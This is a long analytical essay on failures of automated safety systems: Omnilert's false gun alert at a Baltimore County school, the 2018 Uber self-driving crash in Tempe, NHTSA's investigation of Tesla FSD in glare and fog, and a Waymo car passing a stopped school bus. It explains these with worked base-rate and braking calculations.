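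The principal did check the image, so automation bias alone does not explain the mistake. But enlarging a blurred shape near a boy's hip is a poor way to tell whether it is a gun, especially for someone whom the software has just warned about one. The principal needed to know that three people had already ruled out a gun, but that information was in another message. If the alert itself had changed to "cancelled" wherever somebody opened it, the principal's caution would have done no harm. As a step in this direction, the inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everybody sees an alert in the same format.

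The warning also got stronger as people passed it along. At 7:04 it was for a possible gun awaiting review, but by the time officers arrived it was for a suspicious person with a weapon. An officer responding to such a report has good reason to be frightened and can't tell from the wording that it began with a detector's uncertain classification of a few pixels.

The police department had the information to stop the police response, since one of its own officials had helped cancel the alert. But the responding officers had not seen the cancellation, according to Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. The inspector general found that the procedures allowed cancelled alerts to reach police as if they were active threats. The district also loses control of an alert once police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system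 didn't discriminate based on color when mistaking*.

Administrators may have had little training. The district told investigators that they had received in-person training before the system went live, but it had no attendance logs to confirm this. There had been only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training. The district retrained all its administrators in November 2025, and the inspector general recommended repeating the training twice a year and reconsidering how many people receive alerts.

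### Why most gun alerts are false

A detector can be right about almost every image and still produce mostly false alerts, because it examines a vast number of images and very few show a gun. The numbers in the following example are invented, except for the 7,000 cameras, which is roughly the number the district has given.

Suppose each camera supplies one image a second for ten hours a day. That makes 252 million images a day, or about 45 billion in a school year of 180 days. Suppose the software wrongly reports a gun once in every 100 million images. Suppose also that one real gun comes into view each year, and the software has a 90% chance of detecting it. Then:

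false alerts a year = 45.36 billion / 100 million ≈ 454

real alerts a year = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

share of alerts that are real = 0.9 / (0.9 + 454) ≈ 0.2%

So about 499 in 500 alerts are false, even though the software correctly classifies 99.999999% of images without a gun. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption.

| Change | False alerts a year | Real alerts a year | Share that are real |
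| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 454 | 0.9 | 0.2% |
| The software detects every gun | 454 | 1 | 0.2% |
| The software makes a tenth as many false reports | 45 | 0.9 | 1.9% |
| Ten guns a year come into view | 454 | 9 | 1.9% |
| Reviewers remove 96% of false alerts and no real ones | 18 | 0.9 | 4.7% |

Better detection of real guns barely changes the share of alerts that are false. Reducing false reports helps a lot, but even with a tenth as many, about 98% of alerts would still be false. The errors would also come in clusters, because software that mistakes an object for a gun in one image will probably do so again in the next. A sensible system would merge these into a single alert.

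The real figures follow the same pattern. The company's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required notifying the police. At those rates, of every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required notifying the police.

In their lawsuit, the students treat the last figure as a false-positive rate of more than 99%. Matthews points out that this overstates the rate, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. It is reasonable for the software to flag a realistic toy gun, even though the alert may not require police.

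The lawsuit also alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that Allen had a gun. How can that fit with a rate below 1%? One possible answer is that the score reflects the mix of pictures in the developer's tests and not the mix in a school. Suppose half the objects in those tests were guns, and that a score of 90% was correct there nine times in ten. The picture then supplies evidence of 9 to 1 in favour of a gun. If only one in 1,000 of the gun-like objects on a school's cameras is really a gun, Bayes' rule gives:

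1 : 999 × 9 : 1 = 9 : 999, or about 0.9%

These numbers are invented too, and nobody outside the company can tell from a single alert how Omnilert's scores behave in general. But an operator who reads "90%" as the chance that a student is armed could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. It would be more useful for a principal to know how many of the district's previous alerts had needed the police.

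Omnilert defends a sensitive detector by saying that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". It has a point, because raising the threshold to avoid false alarms like Allen's would probably mean missing more guns. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing the company, alleging that its software failed to identify the gunman's weapon before he fired. The lawsuit also alleges that Omnilert didn't adequately disclose limits involving camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility, the kind of conditions an ODD would specify.

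However, the argument for a sensitive detector only justifies having someone check the picture quickly. It doesn't justify sending armed officers before that person has answered, and especially not after they have said there is no gun. Checking takes a minute, so it is worth doing even if 99 alerts in 100 lead to nothing. Pointing guns at four teenagers needs much better evidence because someone could be killed.

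### The lawsuit and the replies

The four students sued in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County on 17 November 2026. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert*, the case page published by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The students allege that the police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that school officials lacked adequate procedures for false alerts, and that Omnilert provided its service negligently. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

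According to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, the complaint contrasts the rate of false alerts with Omnilert's marketing, which promised "reliable 24x7 monitoring" and said the software could distinguish guns from phones, hand tools and common office objects. The complaint also alleges that one officer at the scene told the students "AI is not the best", and that another muttered about "stupid AI cameras". If so, at least some officers had a fairly accurate idea of the detector's limits, but this did little to help the students because the call had gone out as a report of a person with a weapon.

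Omnilert apologised to the students and said what they went through should not have happened. It also defended the process, noting that the school's safety staff cancelled the alert in about two minutes and that everyone who had received the alert was notified of the cancellation. "That is exactly why human review matters," the company said. The district's timeline supports the two-minute figure. But a notification can be missed, and the person who missed this one called for help. The district declined to comment on pending litigation. It had earlier said that the inspector general's report confirmed the district's own review and that it would adopt the recommendations.

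The students want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert or comparable systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Their lawyers recommend going further than the district's retraining. They want cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system, dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone, and officers to know when a call began with an AI alert. They also want the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation.

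The last of these has a drawback, because three people looking at the same poor image can all be wrong, and a principal who sees a gun they missed should be able to get the police at once. The dispatch check is easier to defend because it needn't stop officers from coming. They would arrive knowing that reviewers had found no gun, and the check would work even if a principal forgot the training. If the precinct had checked after the call at 7:17, it would have found a cancellation made eleven minutes earlier.

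## The 2018 Uber crash and the pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test vehicle driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. At Kenwood, three people corrected the software's mistake, though the principal missed the correction. In Tempe, only the safety driver could correct the software. She was looking down, and the first alert came a fifth of a second before impact.

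The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own driving system. The system was a conventional perception pipeline, in which each step feeds the next, rather than a VLM. It detected objects with eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Software then labelled each object, predicted where it would go and planned the car's path.

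### What the software expected of each object

The prediction step relied on assumptions about context that the system's designers had built in. The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains that an object's label determined what goal, if any, the software gave it. The software expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to travel along it with the traffic, and treated an object labelled "other" (unknown) as stationary. It gave no goal to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, but could still predict a path from the person's measured speed if the label stayed "pedestrian".

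The designers had made no provision for jaywalking. According to the NTSB's final analysis, the system could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not account for them crossing there. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* goes further than the NTSB, reporting that the system could recognise pedestrians only near crosswalks.

Uber had good reason to know that this assumption was false. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training course used motorised dummies to prepare them. Where Herzberg crossed, the central strip had a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway, although signs directed people to the crosswalk. The mapped route, the dry road,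 the darkness and the car's speed were all within the operational design domain (ODD) that Uber had set.

### The last six seconds

The NTSB reconstructed the following sequence from the car's data. Herzberg was crossing from the left, and the car was in the right-hand lane.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the car did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 44 mph (71 km/h) |
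| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the left lane | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around the object |
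| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detected an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | The operator took the wheel |
| 0 | | | Hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

The car lost a few miles an hour before impact only because it was slowing for a planned right turn. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

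Uber added the one-second delay deliberately, to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. It defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The concern about false alarms was reasonable because needless hard braking can cause rear-end crashes. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB doesn't say that false alarms caused these collisions.

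What the software did after the delay is harder to defend. If hard braking within its limits could still prevent the collision, it braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe. When the software detected the emergency, the car was travelling at about 19.3 metres per second and was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from that moment:

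impact speed = √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second, or 18 mph

This is a best case, because braking force takes time to build up, and Uber's limit on how quickly it could do so would have removed much of the gain. Even so, a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slower impact.

### How a steady walker came to look stationary

Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. In an example with invented numbers, a woman is walking towards the car's path at a steady 1.4 metres per second, and the car is four seconds from her crossing point. The software measures her position once a second and changes her label every time.

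| Time | Her distance from the car's path | Predicted distance when the car arrives, history kept | Predicted distance when the car arrives, history discarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 5.6 m | Unknown | 5.6 m |
| 1 s | 4.2 m | 0 m | 4.2 m |
| 2 s | 2.8 m | 0 m | 2.8 m |
| 3 s | 1.4 m | 0 m | 1.4 m |

Two positions are enough to calculate her speed:

(5.6 − 4.2) / 1 = 1.4 metres per second

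In the remaining three seconds she will cover 4.2 metres, exactly the distance to the car's path. Software that keeps a history of her positions can therefore predict the collision three seconds ahead. If it discards that history, it has only one position at a time and treats her as a series of new, stationary objects outside the car's path.

At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had kept the same label long enough to use some history, but it still predicted that Herzberg would travel along the next lane. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves only 14 centimetres sideways in a tenth of a second, which is weak evidence against a strong expectation that bicycles follow lanes. A longer history would have provided better evidence, but the software erased what it had when the label next changed.

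Some safety engineers questioned why the label mattered so much. Driscoll (2019), in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, argued that for now a car needs only two classes of object, those it must not hit and those it can hit harmlessly, such as plastic bags. A car can work out that something moving steadily towards its path will soon be in it without knowing what the thing is. Labels are still useful for things standing at the kerb, since a child may suddenly run out and a lamp post won't. Peter Ladkin, in the same exchange, thought that any decent search for hazards would have found both the missing class for pedestrians outside a crosswalk and the discarded tracking history.

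### The safety operator

Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was alone in the car. Uber's rules banned phones and required her to watch the road and the driving system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, report unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency.

Video from inside the car shows that the safety driver was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. Her final glance began about six seconds before the crash and lasted about five, so it covered nearly the whole period in which the software was relabelling Herzberg.

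Vasquez told investigators she had been using the tablet, but its records show that she had not. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone. But according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in*, her lawyers later said she was reading Uber's staff messages on a work phone and the show was playing on her own phone, on the passenger seat.

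The system did not warn the driver until it was too late to prevent the crash. The tablet showed the route and the car's movement, but no alert sounded when the software kept relabelling the pedestrian or when it began to hold back braking. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to switch off in autonomous mode, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes couldn't prioritise between their commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. Even if the driver hadn't responded, it would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

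The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. That estimate may be generous because a person supervising a self-driving car, unlike an ordinary driver, must first decide whether the car will brake by itself. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and operators learn to wait when the car usually handles situations without them.

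### What Uber assumed about attention

Uber's design relied on an attentive operator to recognise any hazard that the software mishandled. Like Bainbridge in 1983, the NTSB stressed that people are very bad at this kind of monitoring. It added that they get worse as failures become rarer, and called the resulting inattention automation complacency. The NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor and did not find that Vasquez misunderstood the system, but knowing a system's limits is little help to an operator who isn't watching the road.

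Uber had made the job harder about five months earlier by removing the second operator, who sat in the passenger seat and recorded events. Uber said the new tablet made the recording simple enough for one person. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, told Wired in *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) that companies typically used solo operators only with more mature software, and that the change made his colleagues "very uneasy". Former employees also described pressure to "crush miles". Uber denied that it made the change to cut costs.

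The company also had evidence that operators were using their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them, although managers rarely checked the videos. One, Adam Caplinger, took a photograph on his first day alone and reported himself. The video showed that he had kept typing while the car was moving, which he didn't remember. Vasquez's supervisor never reviewed any video of her. Five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives to urge them to put a second operator back in each car.

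### The NTSB's findings and Uber's changes

The NTSB gave as the probable cause Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car's automation, which it put down to her being "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It listed these contributing factors:

- Uber's self-driving division had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of its operators, and no adequate mechanisms for addressing their automation complacency. The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.
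- Herzberg, who was impaired, crossed outside a crosswalk. Tests had found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.
- The Arizona Department of Transportation did not oversee automated-vehicle testing sufficiently.

The NTSB did not name the discarded history or the braking delay in this list, but it criticised both elsewhere, and they plausibly fall under poor risk assessment.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with many changes:

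| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks | No expected goal | May be crossing the road |
| Movement history after a new label | Discarded | Kept |
| Braking in an emergency | Delayed by one second; hard only if it would prevent a collision | No deliberate delay; hard even if it would only soften a collision |
| Volvo's warning and automatic braking | Off in autonomous mode | On |
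| Operators in the car | One | Two |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of video | A camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor |
| Top speed in tests | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber also set up a separate safety department and moved its radars to another frequency to stop them interfering with Volvo's. It reported that the new software, when run on the sensor data from the crash, identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This result is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself and already knew which case the software had to pass. Uber also found that removing the braking delay did not increase false alarms, but only at speeds of up to 25 mph.

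The designers could add the missing goal directly because they had specified the goals themselves. A VLM learns its assumptions about context from training data, so its developers can't add a missing one in the same way.

### How far the operator was to blame

Only Vasquez was held criminally responsible. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, KQED reported. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the judge, according to LAist. Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time.

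Street-safety advocates quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) objected to charging the operator alone. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that hadn't put safety first, according to Insurance Journal (2019). A human-factors critique by Visual Expert argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by explaining how badly people supervise automated cars and then naming the operator's failure to supervise as the probable cause.

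The contradiction is less clear than it appears in the critique. Poor vigilance can explain why an operator who is watching the road reacts late, but it doesn't excuse Vasquez for looking at a phone, whichever phone it was. She broke a clear rule, and she would probably have had time to brake if she had been watching.

But focusing on Vasquez isn't the best way to find a remedy. Uber already knew that some operators used their phones, and firing nine of them had not solved the problem. If it had replaced her with another lone operator, the software would still have discarded its record of Herzberg's movements, and Herzberg's safety would still have depended on one person looking up at the right moment.

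## Tesla's driving system in glare, fog and dust

Unlike Vasquez in Tempe, some Tesla drivers may not even have known that they had to watch the road, according to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust that involve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises.

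### Driving with cameras alone

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies entirely on cameras and software to detect the road, vehicles and pedestrians and to project a path forward, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation. NHTSA does not describe FSD as a vision-language model. Tesla's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times, as Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, reminded the company.

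Tesla's cars once used radar as well as cameras. When the company began switching to cameras alone in mid-2021, it also introduced degradation detection, which warns the operator when the sensors no longer work well enough.

A car with two kinds of sensor, such as radar and cameras, can compare their readings. If the radar detects something ahead and the camera doesn't, one of them is wrong. A car with only cameras has to judge whether its images are good enough from the images themselves. That is hard because a washed-out image may show no vehicle whether the lane is empty or glare is hiding one.

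An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose there is a vehicle close ahead 30% of the time, and the software never reports one that isn't there. It misses 1% of vehicles in clear conditions and 80% in strong glare. If it reports nothing, the chance that there is a vehicle ahead is:

clear: (0.3 × 0.01) / (0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7) ≈ 0.4%

glare: (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26%

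The software's output is the same in both cases, so unless the system detects the glare, it will treat a one-in-four chance of a vehicle as negligible.

When glare, fog or dust leaves little visible in an image, a driving system depends on its assumptions about roads, as VLMs did when they answered driving questions from black images. But NHTSA hasn't said how FSD handles a lane that its cameras can't capture clearly, so the crashes may involve a context prior, or the cameras may have failed to register what was there.

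### From four crashes to nine

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 28 November 2023 | A Tesla using FSD in reduced visibility hits and kills a pedestrian |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla files its report of the crash with NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins developing an update to its degradation detection |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering four crashes and about 2.4 million vehicles |
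| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering nine crashes and about 3.2 million vehicles |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 detailed requests for information |

Tesla took seven months to report the fatal crash. NHTSA is auditing the company over other late reports, after finding numerous crashes that Tesla reported several months or more after they happened (NHTSA, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

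NHTSA changed its definition of the suspected defect during the investigation. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) defined the defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026, NHTSA was defining it as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. A system that can't drive in fog but tells the driver so in good time could have the first defect without the second.

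NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026). This stage usually takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, so a result would come by about September 2027. The analysis can end without a recall.

### What NHTSA has found and what it suspects

The nine crashes killed one person and injured another. NHTSA reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, where FSD also failed to detect the conditions or gave too little warning. In each of these additional crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA's wording ties this finding to the additional crashes, but Electrek applies it to all of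 them, even though the fatal crash involved a pedestrian.

Whether FSD has a general defect is still an open question. NHTSA says the data "raise concerns" about the system, "both as originally deployed and later updated", and refers in its July letter to an "alleged defect". Electrek overstates how settled the matter is when it reports that the agency has found that FSD fails to warn drivers.

Nine such crashes are known among 3.2 million vehicles, but Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from identifying them consistently. The agency thinks the company may have under-reported crashes as a result. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

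Crash counts can't show how often the warnings work, because they leave out drives on which FSD detected the fog and the driver took over in time. NHTSA has asked for some of the missing figures, including monthly miles driven with FSD on and the number of times degradation detection was right, missed a problem or raised a false alarm.

Tesla concluded that its update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if it had been installed. Affecting a crash could mean preventing it or only producing an earlier alert. Tesla apparently expected the update to make no difference in the other six.

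### What the drivers may not have known

The July letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), explains the agency's focus on warnings. It states that the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers "may have been unaware" either that conditions had impaired FSD's ability to detect and respond to hazards or that they themselves were responsible for intervening.

A driver can see fog or glare without seeing how it affects the car's cameras. The driver can lower a sun visor or lean to one side and get a tolerable view of the road while a camera facing the same sun records mostly white. Meanwhile the car continues at a steady speed, which suggests that the system is working. A driver whose car has got through fog several times before has even more reason to think so, though those trips may have gone well by luck.

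Electrek describes a worse case, in which condensation forms inside a camera's housing while the driver can see the road clearly. NHTSA doesn't list such condensation among the conditions in the nine crashes, and Electrek gives no figures for how often it happens.

A driver may realise that FSD is performing poorly and still expect it to slow down, or to hand over formally when it can't continue safely. Such a driver could be watching the road and still intervene too late. An alert that the cameras are impaired would correct the belief that FSD is working normally, but to correct the belief that FSD will act first, it would also have to include an instruction to take over.

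NHTSA inferred all this from the circumstances of the crashes, and its letter doesn't quote any of the drivers. Some of them may have understood the system well but been looking at a phone. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any research on how closely customers' expectations of FSD in poor visibility match what it can do, which may provide better evidence.

### How far a car travels before the driver brakes

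NHTSA asked Tesla to state each delay between a condition coming into view and FSD disengaging. The table gives invented times for a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), and includes the driver's reaction and braking.

| Step | Time | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glare comes into view, and the system recognises it | 2 s | 60 m |
| The system alerts the driver | 1 s | 30 m |
| The driver looks up, understands and starts braking | 2.5 s | 75 m |
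| The car brakes to a stop | 4.3 s | 64 m |
| Total | 9.8 s | 229 m |

The last distance assumes firm braking at 7 metres per second squared:

braking distance = 30² / (2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres

If a car has stopped in the lane 150 metres beyond the point where the glare begins, and FSD never detects it, the outcome depends on how long the system takes to recognise the glare and alert the driver.

| Delay before the alert | Distance left when braking starts | Result |
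| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75 m | Stops 11 m short |
| 1 s | 45 m | Hits the car at 37 mph |
| 2 s | 15 m | Hits the car at 59 mph |
| 3 s | None | Hits the car at 67 mph, before the driver brakes |

With a three-second delay, the driver gets two seconds' warning and still can't brake before the collision. In some of the cases NHTSA reviewed, the alert came immediately before the crash, too late to help.

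The same delay can be harmless in other traffic. If the vehicle ahead were moving at 20 metres per second, the gap would shrink by only 10 metres a second, and 95 metres would remain when the driver started to brake. A Tesla that entered the glare a third slower, at 20 metres per second (45 mph), would stop 11 metres short of the stationary car even with the full three-second delay, so slowing down would do as much good here as instant detection.

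NHTSA has also asked whether FSD slows, brakes or steers before it disengages, and how long it keeps control after an alert. If FSD gave up control as soon as it alerted the driver, nobody would be driving during the 2.5 seconds the driver needs to react.

### A yellow alert without a chime

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of the effect on drivers. Removing the chime looks hard to defend, since a driver who isn't looking at the screen will miss a silent alert.

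But drivers will learn to ignore a system that chimes at every patch of haze. Uber held back braking in Tempe to avoid false alarms, and Tesla may have had a similar motive. NHTSA has asked about every update since April 2023 that reduced false detections of poor visibility or the needless braking they caused, and whether the system then missed more real cases. One compromise would be to show a silent message for mild haze and sound the chime when FSD can no longer reliably track vehicles ahead, which would require the system to measure how poor its view is.

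NHTSA also asked whether drivers can swipe alerts away, and how many alerts each car produced on the drive that ended in a crash. One category for those alerts is "non-driver facing", which suggests FSD may record some visibility problems without alerting the driver.

### Photon counting and other replies from Tesla

According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that it had developed a breakthrough called direct photon counting, which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the software works from the camera sensor's raw measurements of light instead of a processed picture, in which a bright sun can wash out everything near it.

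The update could plausibly help with glare. It should help less with fog and dust, which scatter or block light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results, a list of the car models and software versions that have the update, and an assessment of whether it would have improved detection in each crash. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

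NHTSA has also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency says appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Radar works much better than cameras in fog and dust, so it might have detected some of the vehicles that FSD lost track of. But the document isn't public, and its title is poor evidence of its conclusions. Radar also doesn't guarantee safety, since Uber's car had eight radars when it hit Herzberg.

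Tesla's reply to the July letter was due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the letter's 24 requests, including those on photon counting, the radar document, the individual crashes and the alerts. As of 5 December 2026, no reply appears to be public, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the investigation.

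### Claims about weather and attention

NHTSA's letter lists 15 examples of what Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, have told the public about FSD. For each one, the agency asks whether it is accurate, whether it implies more capability than the system has, and whether Tesla plans to revise it. They include:

| Source | Statement | Context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla | FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" | A reply to a video of FSD in poor visibility, which the driver was filming |
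| Musk | FSD "can operate in all conditions" | A reply to a post saying that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight |
| Musk | "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" | A reply to a user asking about texting while FSD drives |
| Musk | "Make your espresso on the road while your Tesla drives itself" | A post with a video of a driver leaning back, out of reach of the steering wheel |
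| Tesla | "Drives for You" | Text on Tesla's website, with a footnote in smaller print saying that the driver must supervise |

Someone who believed the claims about whiteouts and "all conditions" would have no reason to take over in fog. The posts about texting and espresso suggest that the driver needn't be ready to take over at all. Together, these statements could produce both misunderstandings that NHTSA suspects.

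The whiteout claim may be true in a narrow sense, because the video could show a car getting through safely. But one successful drive doesn't show that FSD can do this reliably, and a driver holding a phone in one hand is in a poor position to test whether it can.

None of this proves that the statements contributed to the crashes. Many of the statements use the name "FSD Supervised", which Tesla adopted after California regulators brought a case against it in November 2023, so they almost certainly came too late to influence the driver in that month's fatal crash.

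In a 2025 message to Tesla, NHTSA's Topka had already questioned a feature that appeared to promote FSD to drowsy drivers, and warned that it could encourage them to rely on the system too much. Topka also cited a public statement that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention", and asked how Tesla reconciled such statements with its manuals.

Safety statistics can also affect how much drivers trust FSD. A letter to NHTSA released by Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation in arguing that Tesla had promoted the system with misleading and incomplete figures.

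### The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) objected to Tesla's product names. Starting in May 2021, Tesla advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves then and still can't, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

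Tesla argued that it had repeatedly told customers they must supervise, and that "capability" meant what the cars would be able to do after future software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). A buyer who read these disclosures would have known to watch the road. But they contradict an advertisement saying that the person in the driver's seat did not have to do anything, and a buyer could reasonably have believed either one.

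An administrative law judge ruled against Tesla, finding that its naming followed an unlawful tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek (2026). The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV adopted the ruling on 16 December 2025. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence.

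The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and avoided the suspension. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that the company still disputes the ruling, and that its complaint, dated 13 February 2026, says the DMV "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser.

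The California ruling covers how Tesla sold its cars, and doesn't establish what any particular driver believed. In a separate case over claims that Tesla's cars could fully drive themselves, a similar lack of evidence kept owners from suing as a group. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that a federal appeals court ruled against them in October 2026 because there was no proof that they had all seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware.

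## Waymo, stopped school buses and the remote helper's answer

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs cars with nobody at the wheel, so its software can't hand over to a driver as Tesla's does. When the software's reading of a scene is uncertain, it can send a question to remote assistance, a person who answers but doesn't drive the car. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a question about it. The remote assistant gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding.

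The car used Waymo's fifth-generation automated driving system. Neither the NTSB nor NHTSA describes that system as a VLM.

### Six vehicles on East Oltorf Street

The sequence comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The westbound bus had stopped in the right-hand lane with its red lights flashing and its two driver's-side stop arms extended. The Waymo was heading east with nobody inside. The road had no central divider, the weather was clear, and it was daylight.

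1. The Waymo stopped for the bus, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right.
5. A helper in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
6. The Waymo set off and passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out. A car behind it did the same.

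There was no crash. The report gives no times for these steps and leaves it unclear whether all three cars in step 2 had passed before the Waymo sent its question.

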